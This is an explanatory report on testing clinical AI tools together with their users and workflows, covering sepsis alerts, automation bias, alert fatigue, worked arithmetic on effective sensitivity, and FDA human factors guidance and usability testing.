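# Testing the Safety of AI as Part of the Work of the People Who Use It

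## Why a model's accuracy does not settle whether its use is safe

Testing an AI system in use means testing the software together with the people who work with it, the screen that shows them its output and the rules they work under. Developers more often test the model alone, by running it on stored cases with known answers and counting how often it is right. A model can do well on that test without changing its users' decisions, or can even make them worse. Most of the evidence on the difference between a model's accuracy and its effect on decisions comes from medicine. Hospitals have installed a lot of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians alerts, predictions or advice about a patient, with or without machine learning.

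Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute over one AI alert. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that clinicians try to treat early. Following protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not remove fluid fast enough, so a rapid infusion might build up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to proceed anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, to raise her blood pressure without adding fluid. The account is Hart's, and the hospital would not comment on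 the case.

An alert helps only if someone notices it, understands it, believes it and acts on it. The charge nurse did all four promptly and as protocol required, and according to Hart, this put the patient in danger. Nothing in the story shows that the flag was wrong, and the woman may well have had sepsis. A test on stored records would have scored the flag as a hit or a false alarm, but neither score would have accounted for the catheter.

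### The parts of the system and the terms for them

A workflow is the whole sequence of tasks, people, tools and rules through which a job gets done. The model is only the part that turns a patient's data into an output. The interface presents that output to people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines the interface broadly in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), including everything a user sees, hears or touches, as well as training, labelling and the logic of the alarms. The operator is the person who uses the output to do the job, in this case a nurse, but in others a radiologist or a programmer. A procedure links the output to an action, as the protocol in Henderson linked a sepsis flag to fluids. The organisation sets staffing levels and decides who receives an alert and who may overrule it.

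Problems can start in any of these parts. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, told Scientific American that a chest-worn sensor being tested in her unit flagged changes in vital signs without giving specifics, and that she often followed up alarms without finding a problem. Even if the sensor is accurate, alerts this vague are a fault in the interface. The hospital dropped the device after finding no clear advantage over its existing monitors. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital, described an organisational problem. He estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, yet hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one, which took nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk.

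Joint performance is how well the operator and the AI do the task together, and it cannot be worked out from how well each does alone. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that nurses and an algorithm seemed to complement each other when tested separately, but that nurses shown misleading predictions misjudged cases they found easy on their own.

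A use error is an action, or a failure to act, by the user that leads to a result the maker did not intend or the user did not expect. The FDA's 2016 definition is narrower. It requires that the user did something other than what the manufacturer expected, that the result surprised the user, that device failure was not the sole cause, and that harm followed or could have. By that definition the charge nurse probably made no use error, because the nurse responded to the alert much as a designer would have hoped. A search for use errors alone would therefore miss some of the ways a hospital can hurt a patient with a working tool.

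Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to miss problems the machine does not flag. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which separates errors of omission from errors of commission. A doctor who overlooks a dangerous dose because no warning appeared makes an error of omission, and a doctor who cancels a sound prescription because of a false warning makes an error of commission. Participants in the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made both kinds of error.

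Under-reliance is ignoring or overriding machine advice that is right. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* calls this tendency algorithm aversion. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating decision support, points out that automation bias and under-reliance coexist in the same clinical environment. Managers therefore cannot fix both by telling staff to trust the software more, or to trust it less. Staff need to trust correct alerts and distrust incorrect ones, which is much harder to teach.

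Alert fatigue is a declining response to alerts because there are many and most are unhelpful. A related measure is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, called alert fatigue poorly defined and described two mechanisms that might produce it. One is cognitive overload, from the amount and complexity of the work and the effort of telling informative alerts from the rest. The other is desensitisation to repeated alerts. The remedies would differ, because more staff might relieve overload without reducing desensitisation. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review that aimed to harmonise the definitions for alarms, found that much of the literature did not define the term. A low response rate also need not mean fatigue of either kind. One clinician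 interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that the alerts were so ineffective that nobody relied on them, and so there was no fatigue.

### From output to outcome

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) divides the route to patient harm into five stages. The first is an upstream fault. Developers may have chosen a poor target for the model to predict, trained it on unrepresentative data, or changed the software, or the model may receive measurements that differ from those it was trained on. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) gives an example from eye screening. In validation, an algorithm for diabetic eye disease flagged 87% of the people who had the disease (its sensitivity). In public clinics in northern India, its sensitivity was 60–80%, partly because the cameras in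 routine use took poorer images.

The second stage is the AI's behaviour, where the fault shows as a misclassification, an omission, false confidence or an unsafe recommendation. Accuracy measures this stage, and failures here matter. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, in use at hundreds of US hospitals, missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis when researchers tested it at a large academic centre. At the third stage, people respond within their workflow by accepting the output, questioning it, putting it off, ignoring it or checking it. The fourth stage is the resulting decision about a test, a treatment, a referral, a discharge or a bed. The fifth is harm, in which Sebin and Karaman Sebin include injury, delay, unequal access, breaches of privacy, and extra burden on staff where it makes care worse. They do not claim that events always run in this order.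 Real cases branch, loop back and skip stages, and many stop before anyone comes to harm.

So a wrong output may do nothing. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya that used a large language model for decision support. Reviewers judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of 1,469 encounters. In 67 of the 115 the recommendation went on to appear in the final documentation; in the other 48 it dropped out somewhere along the way. Counting only the model's errors would overstate the danger by a wide margin, and trusting the clinicians to catch them would have been worse, since they let through more than half. (A line in the notes is still a step short of an injury.)

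A correct output can also do harm. A hospital that lowers the threshold of a screening model will find more cases, but may then send its specialists more referrals than they can see. Everyone would then wait longer, including the patients who most need to be seen, and this could happen even if every alert were correct. Hart's patient is a smaller example, if she did have sepsis.

The framework comes from a perspective article that illustrates it with selected literature rather than a systematic search, and nobody has yet tested it prospectively. This report uses it to organize the evidence, which is thinnest on the steps between a model's output and the patient's outcome. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a scoping review, found verified measures of workflow or process in only 13 of its records, or 4.7%. It also found that the tools with real clinical benefit tended to have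 few such steps. In colonoscopy, a detection system marks a suspicious spot in the doctor's field of view at the moment of decision. Sepsis alerts pass through several people before anyone treats the patient, and their results varied more. Much depends on whether the alert goes to a nurse, a physician or a rapid response team, and on what level of risk calls for escalation. Studies treat these questions inconsistently, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*.

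### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much the middle of the path can cost. A hospital screens 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are ill. The model flags 40 of the 50, a sensitivity of 80%, and raises 95 false alarms. Of its 135 alerts 40 are right, so the positive predictive value is about 30%. Staff see 90% of the alerts, believe 60% of those they see, and act in time on 80% of those they believe. For the 40 ill patients with an alert, that means staff see 36 of the alerts, believe about 22 and act in time on about 17. The effective sensitivity, the share of all ill patients whom the alert actually helps, is the product of the four rates:

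0.80 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 0.35

The model finds 80% of the ill patients, and the hospital helps 35% of them through the alert. Overall accuracy is even less informative. The model is right about 895 of the 1,000 patients (89.5%), while software that never raised an alert would be right about 950 (95%).

Suppose the developers improve the model until it flags all 50 ill patients. If staff respond as before, the alert helps 22 of them, or 43%. If the model instead stays the same and the hospital persuades staff to believe 80% of the alerts they see, the alert helps 23. On these figures, a modest change in how staff respond helps slightly more patients than a model that flags every ill patient.

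That gain also leads to more unnecessary treatment if staff believe false alarms as readily as true ones. Staff would treat 41 patients who are well at the old rates and 55 at the new ones. The hospital would do better if staff believed more of the true alerts without believing more of the false ones. A test of the model alone does not measure this, because it depends on how the staff and the model perform together.

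Adjusting one of these rates also changes the others. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold, so that the model flags 45 of the ill patients and 285 of the well ones. Sensitivity rises to 90%, but the positive predictive value falls to about 14%. If the extra false alerts lead staff to believe 40% of the alerts they see instead of 60%, the alert helps 13 ill patients, down from 17 before the change. Only a test with operators can show whether belief would fall that far.

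*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for some of these steps, from two years of using a machine-learning sepsis alert at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins system. Of 9,805 patients whose records later met the criteria for sepsis, the system flagged 8,033, a sensitivity of 82%. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of all alerts, and for 73% within three hours. Other systems typically get a response to between 6% and 45% of alerts. When the patient did have sepsis and a clinician evaluated the alert, the clinician confirmed it 71% of the time. So although clinicians received this tool unusually well, they confirmed alerts for only 5,388 of the 9,805 patients, or 55%, and some of those confirmations came too late to be of much use.

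Whether an alert counts as correct depends on the standard used to judge it. The system flagged 31,591 patients, with a positive predictive value of about 25% by the sepsis criteria later applied to their records. Clinicians, judging at the time, confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated, but about half of the patients with confirmed alerts did not meet the later criteria. The counts alone are not enough to determine whether the clinicians saw sepsis in patients who did not have it or the criteria missed patients who did.

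Henry and colleagues also found that clinicians' responses varied with factors outside the model. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, and more likely to dismiss a true alert in the evening or at night. These are associations in observational data, but a single rate for "believed" leaves out this variation.

They also found that clinicians more often dismissed true alerts when the patient lacked key symptoms of sepsis, whereas the arithmetic above treats all ill patients alike. Staff would probably have found the obvious cases without the alert. If the alerts that staff believe are mostly about those patients, then even the 17 in the example overstates what the alert adds. Effective sensitivity counts all the patients who got timely care through the alert, including any who would have got it anyway. Estimating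 how many would have requires a comparison group.

### Where the idea comes from

Human factors engineering is the oldest of the traditions behind this way of testing. It applies knowledge of human abilities and limits to the design of equipment. The FDA had guidance on the safe use of medical devices by July 2000, replaced it in 2016, and reissued the guidance in August 2026 as *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*. The latest revision updates the definitions and leaves the central framework intact, according to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy. The FDA's *Human Factors Considerations* identifies the users, the environments they work in and the interface as the things to study, and treats the outcome as either correct use or use error. The FDA describes the exchange between user and device as a loop in which the user perceives what the device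 displays, interprets it, decides and acts, and the device responds with something new to perceive. This description suits an infusion pump used by one nurse, but it is less useful for studying a protocol or a chain of command.

Cognitive systems engineering, which Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed in 1983, widened the unit of study to person and machine as one joint system, judged by how well it does the task. In *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, Wilson, Natali and colleagues trace a related line of thought from J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote in 1960 of a symbiosis between people and computers, to the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who showed in the 1980s how people depart from their plans in response to circumstances. On Suchman's view, a written procedure is a poor guide to what operators will do.

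Researchers in health information technology also took the organisation into account. Sebin and Karaman Sebin place their own pathway in this sociotechnical tradition and cite two forerunners, a 2010 model by Dean Sittig and Hardeep Singh and the 2013 SEIPS 2.0 framework by Richard Holden and colleagues. Both treat software as one part of a system that also includes people, tasks and institutions.

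Machine learning then reopened an old gap between building algorithms and putting them to meaningful use, which commentators in the late 2010s called an "AI chasm". Wilson and colleagues attribute much of this gap to how researchers evaluate their models. They call a study situated if a human had to respond to the tool and a bench study if no one did, and they find comparatively few situated studies that collect data prospectively. They also object to calling an algorithm a partner or teammate, because intent and accountability stay with the humans. By contrast, Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins, one of the researchers behind the TREWS study, told Scientific American that AI models should function more like well-trained team members, because people will not work with a colleague who is disruptive or unintelligible. Both sides would still test the tool with its users present.

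### What each kind of evidence observes

Investigators can observe the path from output to outcome at several points, and each method covers only a stretch of it.

| Kind of evidence | Step of the path it observes |
|---|---|
| Analysis on paper | None directly; analysts predict how the operator's response could go wrong and what harm could follow |
| Simulated use | Human and workflow response, in a staged setting |
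| Experiments with right and wrong advice | Human response and decision, on prepared cases |
| Silent trials (the model runs on live data, unseen by staff) | AI behaviour |
| Logs of live systems | AI behaviour, human response and some decisions |
| Observation and interviews | Human and workflow response, in real work |
| Before-and-after comparisons | Decisions and patient outcomes |
| Randomised trials | Decisions and patient outcomes, against a comparison group formed by chance |
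| Incident reports and recalls | Harm and near misses, from which investigators work backwards |

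## Analysis on paper: finding the ways use can go wrong

A team can look for dangerous uses of a tool before anyone has used it by working through the job on paper. The usual method is a use-related risk analysis, a table that lists every user task, how it could go wrong, the harm that could follow and the safeguard against it. Makers of medical devices make these tables during design, and a hospital could do the same for software it builds or buys. A hypothetical example is a sepsis alert that recalculates each patient's probability of sepsis every 15 minutes, shows it on the ward's patient list and notifies the nurse when the probability passes a threshold.

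### Building the table

Analysts start with the users, the uses and the settings. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), a draft guidance for device makers, advises describing each distinct group of users separately, along with features of the setting, such as glare, noise or high levels of activity, that could affect how people use the device. The sepsis alert has at least three groups of users: bedside nurses who see it, charge nurses who move staff and beds around, and physicians who order treatment. An agency nurse on a first night shift may have had no training in it. In an emergency department, nearly every patient is new to the staff, whereas a ward nurse may have known the patient for days and already have a firm opinion of the patient's condition.

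The analysts then break the work into tasks. The tasks for the alert include noticing it, reading the probability, examining the patient, deciding whether to call a physician and recording the decision. The list also needs to include deciding what to do about a patient the software has not flagged. Analysts who built their list by clicking through the screens would miss that task and the errors of omission that can occur in it.

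For each task, the analysts ask what the user must perceive, understand and do. To respond to an alert, a nurse has to see it among everything else on the screen, understand which patient it concerns and what the number means, and call the physician. Under a protocol like the one in Henderson, a nurse about to start fluids also has to notice a patient's dialysis catheter, understand that the kidneys cannot clear the fluid, and hold off. Nothing on the alert's screen would prompt these steps, so the analysts will find them only if their task list includes what the nurse does at the bedside.

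The analysts list each way of failing to perceive, understand or act as a possible use error. Next to it they write the hazardous situation (a patient with sepsis lies untreated) and the harm it could cause (organ failure, death). They record the two separately because someone may still intervene before the harm occurs. Then they list the safeguards. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), a slide presentation by two members of the FDA's human factors team, gives three groups of examples: design features such as interlocks and fail-safes, the wording and layout of the interface, and labels or instructions. An interlock works even when the nurse is exhausted, whereas an instruction in the manual works only if the nurse has read it and remembers it. The table's last column records how the maker will check that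 the safeguard works.

The FDA also expects makers to draw entries from known problems with similar products, from formative evaluations (usability tests during design) and from failure mode and effects analysis, in which analysts ask how each step of a process could fail and what would follow.

Two international standards supply most of the vocabulary. ISO 14971 covers risk management for medical devices in general, including dangers from users, hardware and software. It is the source of the FDA's definitions of hazard, hazardous situation, harm and residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. IEC 62366-1 covers usability engineering, and the FDA draws on it to define the user, the task, the interface and formative evaluation. Roughly, analysts use IEC 62366-1 to find the ways use can go wrong, and ISO 14971 to judge whether the resulting risk is acceptable.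 *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* criticises the usability framework for concentrating on laboratory settings, and says that most such principles predate medical AI and are not tailored to it.

### Why severity decides which tasks are critical

A critical task is one that would or could cause serious harm if the user did it wrongly or not at all. Serious harm means death, or an injury that threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The FDA also counts compromised medical care as harm, which matters for software that has no physical contact with patients.

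This definition leaves out the probability of the error, although the FDA defines use-related risk as a combination of probability and severity. Before a product is in use, nobody has data on how often an error happens, and the people who designed a screen are badly placed to guess how often others will misread it. If a low guess could take a task off the critical list, the makers might never test that task, and nobody would learn that the guess was wrong.

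Rare errors also add up. At the scale of the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, an error affecting one in a thousand flagged patients would have affected about 32 people in two years, but a usability test with a few dozen participants would probably not reveal it.

The rule's drawback is that it covers so many tasks. Several observers, including the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, attacked the 2022 draft because basing it on critical tasks would greatly increase the need for human factors studies, according to BioWorld's *FDA's human factors draft draws fire for introduction of critical task concept*. For a sepsis alert, nearly every task is critical, since late treatment can kill. The label distinguishes the alert from tools whose misuse is merely a nuisance, but it does little to help the alert's designers decide which tasks to worry about most.

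### Four rows for a sepsis alert

The rows below cover errors that matter particularly for AI. All four tasks are critical.

| User task | Possible use error | Hazardous situation and harm | Safeguard | Check on the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a patient with a low score needs a closer look | Nurse follows a wrong low score despite signs of infection | Sepsis goes untreated; organ failure or death | Existing vital-sign triggers stay in force whatever the score | Staged case of an obviously ill patient with a low score |
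| Interpret a score of 30% | Physician reads the probability as a diagnosis | Search for other causes stops; the real illness goes untreated, or unneeded fluids cause overload | Screen states that about 3 in 10 such patients have sepsis, and lists the findings behind the score | Ask users what the number means, then watch what they order |
| Confirm that the tool suits this patient | Staff rely on it for a child, though the developers used only adult data | Score is wrong in either direction; missed sepsis or needless treatment | Software withholds the score from patients under 18 | Staged case of a 15-year-old on an adult ward |
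| Adjust to a new version of the model | Staff do not notice that the same score now means a different risk | Staff wait for a score that now comes too late; delayed treatment | Notice at login; hospital reviews its protocol before the update goes live | Staged shift before and after an update |

The row for the wrong low score belongs in the table because the patient comes to harm only if the nurse also relies on the score. Device failure alone is not a use error, so a maker might want to leave the row out and treat the algorithm's fault only in the software's own hazard analysis. That would drop automation bias from the use analysis where it is most dangerous.

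For the row on the 30% score, a question-and-answer check alone would be too easy to pass. A physician who can explain in a quiet room that 30% is not a diagnosis may still order the standard sepsis treatment at three in the morning without looking for other causes.

The use of a tool often spreads gradually to patients it was not built for. *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices*, from the Dresden research centre EKFZ for Digital Health, describes a paper in *NEJM AI* that names this "indication creep" as one of seven human factors risks of medical AI. Software can easily enforce an age limit because the patient's age is in the record, but it is much harder to exclude patients based on a feature that nobody has entered.

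Updates are a problem because staff learn from experience what a model's scores mean. A nurse who has found that patients above 60% usually deteriorate will keep using 60% after the developers have recalibrated the model. In the US, the maker can ask the FDA to authorise a plan of specific changes in advance, and may then make those changes as written without a new application. The plan is also supposed to cover how users will learn of updates, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Telling users is only part of the safeguard, because the nurse still has to unlearn the old threshold.

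### What the FDA asks to see

On 29 May 2026 the FDA issued its final guidance on how much of this work a maker should include when it applies to market a device. The guidance took effect on 1 August 2026. It is not binding, but FDA reviewers work from it. The maker goes through up to four decision points, which lead to one of three submission categories.

| Decision point | Question for the maker | If yes | If no |
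|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is this a modification of an existing device? | Go to B | Go to C |
| B | Does it change the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling? | Go to C | Category 1 |
| C | Are there critical tasks (new device), or new or affected critical tasks (modified device)? | Go to D | Category 2 |
| D | Given the interface's history, its complexity and the existing safeguards, should the FDA see validation data? | Category 3 | Category 2 |

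In category 1 the maker submits only a conclusion and a high-level summary. In category 2 it also describes the users, settings, training and interface, summarizes known use problems, and explains why it is not sending test data. In category 3 it submits a full report with the use-related risk analysis and the results of human factors validation testing, the FDA's name for summative evaluation. So in the first two categories, the FDA may have to judge a conclusion without seeing the risk table behind it.

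Fiala and Maiorana illustrate the categories with an implanted infusion pump. If the maker enlarges the drug reservoir without changing the dosing or programming, the labelling changes but no critical task does, so the change falls in category 2. If the maker replaces the physician's monochrome screen with a touchscreen tablet, the change falls in category 3 because the interface is complex and has a history of use errors. A new blood lancet involves critical tasks, but its design is simple and similar ones have been on sale for years, so the maker can answer no at decision point D and stay in category 2.

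The 2022 draft had no decision point D, so any new or affected critical task led straight to category 3. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical*, Lenz (2026) interprets the addition as a response to the worry that too many submissions would need test data. Instead of running a new study, a maker whose modification affects a critical task may now argue that its safeguards still work, though the FDA wants "objective evidence" (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*). Lenz doubts that the burden will fall by much, since in her firm's experience FDA reviewers expect results from human factors studies and are likely to ask for them.

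Decision point D suits a pump better than an alert. The FDA describes a complex interface as one that involves programming, monitoring or maintenance, or many steps such as connections and selections. The sepsis alert has a number and perhaps two buttons, so a maker could call it simple, but judging whether to believe the number is hard. At an FDA town hall in July 2026, Maiorana said that AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as complex, and that the agency had avoided a formal definition for such reasons. This leaves the maker and the reviewer with a good deal to negotiate.

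### What the draft on AI would add

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance issued that January, addresses this difficulty more directly. Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, summarise what the guidance would mean for human factors work. Makers would have to consider how users might misread, misapply or lack information, and whether they might rely on the output too much or too little. They would also need to test whether users interpret the output correctly, even where the device is physically easy to operate. For a sepsis tool, that includes checking that clinicians understand what triggered an alert and the model's confidence in it.

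In some cases makers might also have to compare clinicians using the AI with clinicians using a similar device without AI. This would go well beyond a conventional risk table, which lists possible failures but doesn't measure how well clinicians and the AI perform together. Henry and Forton mention one new safeguard, displaying the model's confidence and requiring users to check its work when confidence is low, but this would not address errors the model makes with high confidence.

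The draft is not yet final. The FDA put it on the second-tier list of its fiscal 2026 agenda, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalising it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027. Until it is finalised, makers of AI devices have final guidance on which human factors documents to send, but only draft guidance on the errors that most distinguish AI from other devices.

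### Decision support outside the device rules

None of this applies to software that is not legally a device. US law exempts some clinical decision support software if it informs a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and does not analyse medical images or signals. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can find it hard to tell whether their software is exempt.

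The FDA changed its interpretation of that line in 2026. Danzis and Dworkin (2026) explain in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* that under the 2022 guidance, only software that offered a list of options could qualify for the exemption. They call the new treatment of single recommendations the most consequential change in the revision. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that offers a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

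The hypothetical sepsis alert would probably remain a device, because its purpose is to get treatment started before anyone has had time to work through the data behind the score. A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the guideline and laboratory results behind its choice might well be exempt. The exemption makes sense if clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation do so. Studies could test whether they do, but the maker of exempt software need not submit any such evidence to the FDA. A risk table for such a program would have to come from the hospital or from a maker acting voluntarily.

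### A better algorithm behind the same screen

One of the FDA's examples of category 1 is a system that marks possible lesions on the video during a colonoscopy. The maker improves the algorithm's ability to detect lesions and changes nothing else. The product is a modification (yes at decision point A), and the interface, users, uses, setting, training and labelling stay the same (no at B). In the FDA's sample text for the submission, which is two short paragraphs, the maker states that the change does not affect the interface and needs no further safeguards, so it is sending no new human factors test data.

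Doctors may search less carefully once the software gets better. Suppose the software marks 80 of every 100 lesions, and the doctor accepts all of those marks and finds half of the other 20 unaided. Together they find 90. An improved version marks 84. If the doctor searches as carefully as before, they find 92 together. If the doctor trusts the marks more and finds only a quarter of the remaining 16, they find 88, fewer than before the improvement. These numbers are invented, and they assume a large drop in vigilance for a small gain in accuracy. But Morey and colleagues' experiment with nurses gives some reason to think that the quality of the advice operators see affects their own judgement.

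The FDA's order classifying this type of software, published in the Federal Register (2023), lists false positives and false negatives "due to user overreliance on the device" among the risks to health. The order requires a usability assessment and a label that warns against overreliance. Neither decision point B nor the sample text mentions reliance, although users' reliance could change even if the interface stays the same.

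The FDA says the categories determine what a maker submits, not what it must test. In reply to a question sent in before the July town hall, Fiala said that a category 1 device faces the same standard of validation testing as a similar device in category 3, according to the transcript, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (FDA, 2026). She added that manufacturers should follow their internal procedures to decide when to run such tests. The FDA also recommends that they keep their human factors records whether or not they submit them, and Lenz thinks FDA inspectors may start looking at those records more closely. Human factors are only one part of the review, and the order on lesion detection separately requires clinical performance testing.

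This is a fair answer to a question about paperwork, but it leaves the maker to decide whether to retest doctors, when the maker has already concluded in writing that the change makes no difference to them. If that conclusion is wrong, the FDA would have to find out from an inspection, a request for more data or reports from clinics. A sensible addition would be to ask, at decision point B, whether the change could alter how much users rely on the output. Makers could still justify many algorithm updates in a sentence or two, but they would have to consider the effect on users first.

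### What the table leaves out

Analysts can list only the errors they think of. In Henderson, the danger went unnoticed until a nurse at the bedside spotted it. Extra analysts and records of past problems help, but few such records exist for a new kind of tool. Analysts using this format are also more likely to find mistakes that happen at one identifiable step. The Dresden centre's list of seven risks includes deskilling, in which clinicians gradually lose abilities they no longer practise. This does not happen at any single task in the workflow.

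The analysis also doesn't show how often an error occurs. For any sepsis tool, an obvious row would be "Physician dismisses a true alert", with death listed as the harm. That row would be the same whether clinicians failed to confirm 2% of the true alerts they evaluated or 29%, as at Johns Hopkins.

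## Simulated use: usability tests with representative operators

The FDA wants device makers to test with users as well as analyze risks on paper, because people doing the job often make errors that the analysts didn't expect. In a simulated-use test, nurses or doctors work through staged cases with the tool while observers record what they do. Developers run formative evaluations during design to find problems while they are still cheap to fix. They run a summative evaluation on the finished design to show that people can use it safely.

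### Formative evaluation

A formative evaluation can be quick and informal. For the hypothetical sepsis alert, a designer might show a nurse a drawing of the patient list with one score at 30% and ask the nurse to think aloud. If the nurse takes 30% to mean mild sepsis, the designer can reword the screen that afternoon. Later rounds use working prototypes and give participants less guidance. The maker's employees can take part, although they may know the product too well or hesitate to criticise it.

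Israelski, the director of human factors at the drug company AbbVie, says in the slide presentation *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses* that five to eight users per group are enough for an early round. A problem that affects one user in four has a 76% chance of appearing among five users and a 90% chance among eight. Designers fix the problems they find and test again, so the total number of users tested grows with each round. If a maker skips this stage and then finds design flaws in the summative test, the FDA regards that test as formative, and the maker still needs to run a summative test.

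### A summative study, step by step

The maker first settles the design. The screens, labels and manual tested must match what customers will get. For the sepsis alert, that includes the threshold, the sound and the wording of the notification. The model version should arguably match too, since a recalibrated model would show users different scores.

The test room has to be realistic in any way that could affect use. The FDA mentions dim lighting, several alarms at once, distractions and multitasking. A nurse with nothing to do except wait for a sepsis alert will notice it, so the test needs other patients, other alarms and preferably repeated phone calls.

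The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. The alert has three such groups (bedside nurses, charge nurses and physicians), so its test would need at least 45 participants. The maker's employees can now take part only in rare cases. For a product sold in the US, participants should also live there, because clinical practice and units of measurement differ between countries.

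Participants get the same training that real users would get. The FDA wants a gap between training and testing because people forget what they learn. The gap may be an hour's lunch break or several days. If most users will receive little or no training, the participants should receive none.

The session covers every critical task in the order they would arise at work, and the testers define success for each one beforehand. They include rare situations if an error in them could cause serious harm. Nearly every task involving a sepsis alert is critical, so the maker might have to spread the tasks over more than one session.

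During the tasks, the facilitator interferes as little as possible. Participants no longer think aloud, because people don't normally do that as they work. Observers record use errors, close calls, repeated attempts and signs of confusion. In a close call, someone has difficulty or makes an error but recovers before it does harm. Observers time a task only if speed matters clinically, as it does in treating sepsis.

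Some critical tasks depend on what users understand, which observers cannot see, so the testers ask open, neutral questions. For example, they can ask "Which patients is this score meant for?" but not "You wouldn't use this for a child, would you?", which gives away the answer.

After the participant has finished all the scenarios, an interviewer asks about every error, including any the participant did not notice. Participants who made no errors often point out something that confused them, and the testers count that as a finding too.

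The interviews help the testers work out why an error happened. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, three participants start flushing an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient, and the observers cannot tell why. In the interviews, the three explain that the options on the screen confused them, and two others who made no error report the same confusion. The maker redesigns the screen and retests it, and nobody repeats the error.

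Finally, the maker judges the remaining risk. In another of the FDA's examples, several people testing a blood glucose meter prick a finger without disinfecting it first. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but say "that's just not how I do it". A new design would probably not change this habit, so the maker can argue that the meter's benefits outweigh the risk. The FDA does not accept a promise to fix a known flaw in the next version, or a promise of extra training without data showing that the training works.

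### Errors with an infusion pump

Infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs at a controlled rate, have a long record of use errors and poor design. Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving them, and manufacturers recalled 87 models, according to *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study tested one pump with 12 nurses from two hospitals in Tianjin, China. In a simulated intensive care unit, the nurses carried out 12 operating tasks and looked up seven facts in the manual. They wore head-mounted cameras, and observers watched the live video in the next room. Without warning, an assistant put an air bubble into the line and later unplugged the pump, to see how the nurses would respond to the alarms.

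The observers recorded 79 difficulties, nine near misses and 36 failures. The number of failures overstates the danger, because 13 occurred while nurses were fitting the clamp and handle or fixing the pump to its stand. In more worrying failures, nurses missed an alarm or left it unresolved seven times, and five times they programmed an infusion but never started it. One nurse gave a likely reason for the unstarted infusions. The pumps on that nurse's ward start as soon as the user confirms the settings, whereas this one has a separate start key.

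On a seven-point scale, the nurses rated the pump's ease of use at 6.3 and their own likelihood of making programming errors at 2.1. Wan and colleagues still listed wrong doses, wrong modes and missed alarms among the remaining high-severity problems. A maker relying on the questionnaire would have concluded that the pump was nearly ready. The test had fewer than 15 participants and was in effect formative by the FDA's standard.

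### Why a pass rate does not settle the matter

The FDA does not accept performance targets as evidence of safety, although they would be simpler to use. One such target might be that 90% of first-time users can program a pump within five minutes. According to Israelski, manufacturers tried to game these targets by announcing that they had beaten them and leaving the observed failures unexplained. A 90% success rate is also a poor reason to stop investigating failures if an error could kill a patient.

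*Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* (Oh, Kim and Jang, 2026) reports a test of a system that displays each patient's risk of cardiac arrest as a score from 0 to 100. In Seoul, 22 intensive care nurses received 15 minutes of training, waited ten minutes and then performed 18 tasks in a simulated nurse station. The study set a target success rate of at least 70%. The overall rate was 90%, and all three critical tasks met the target.

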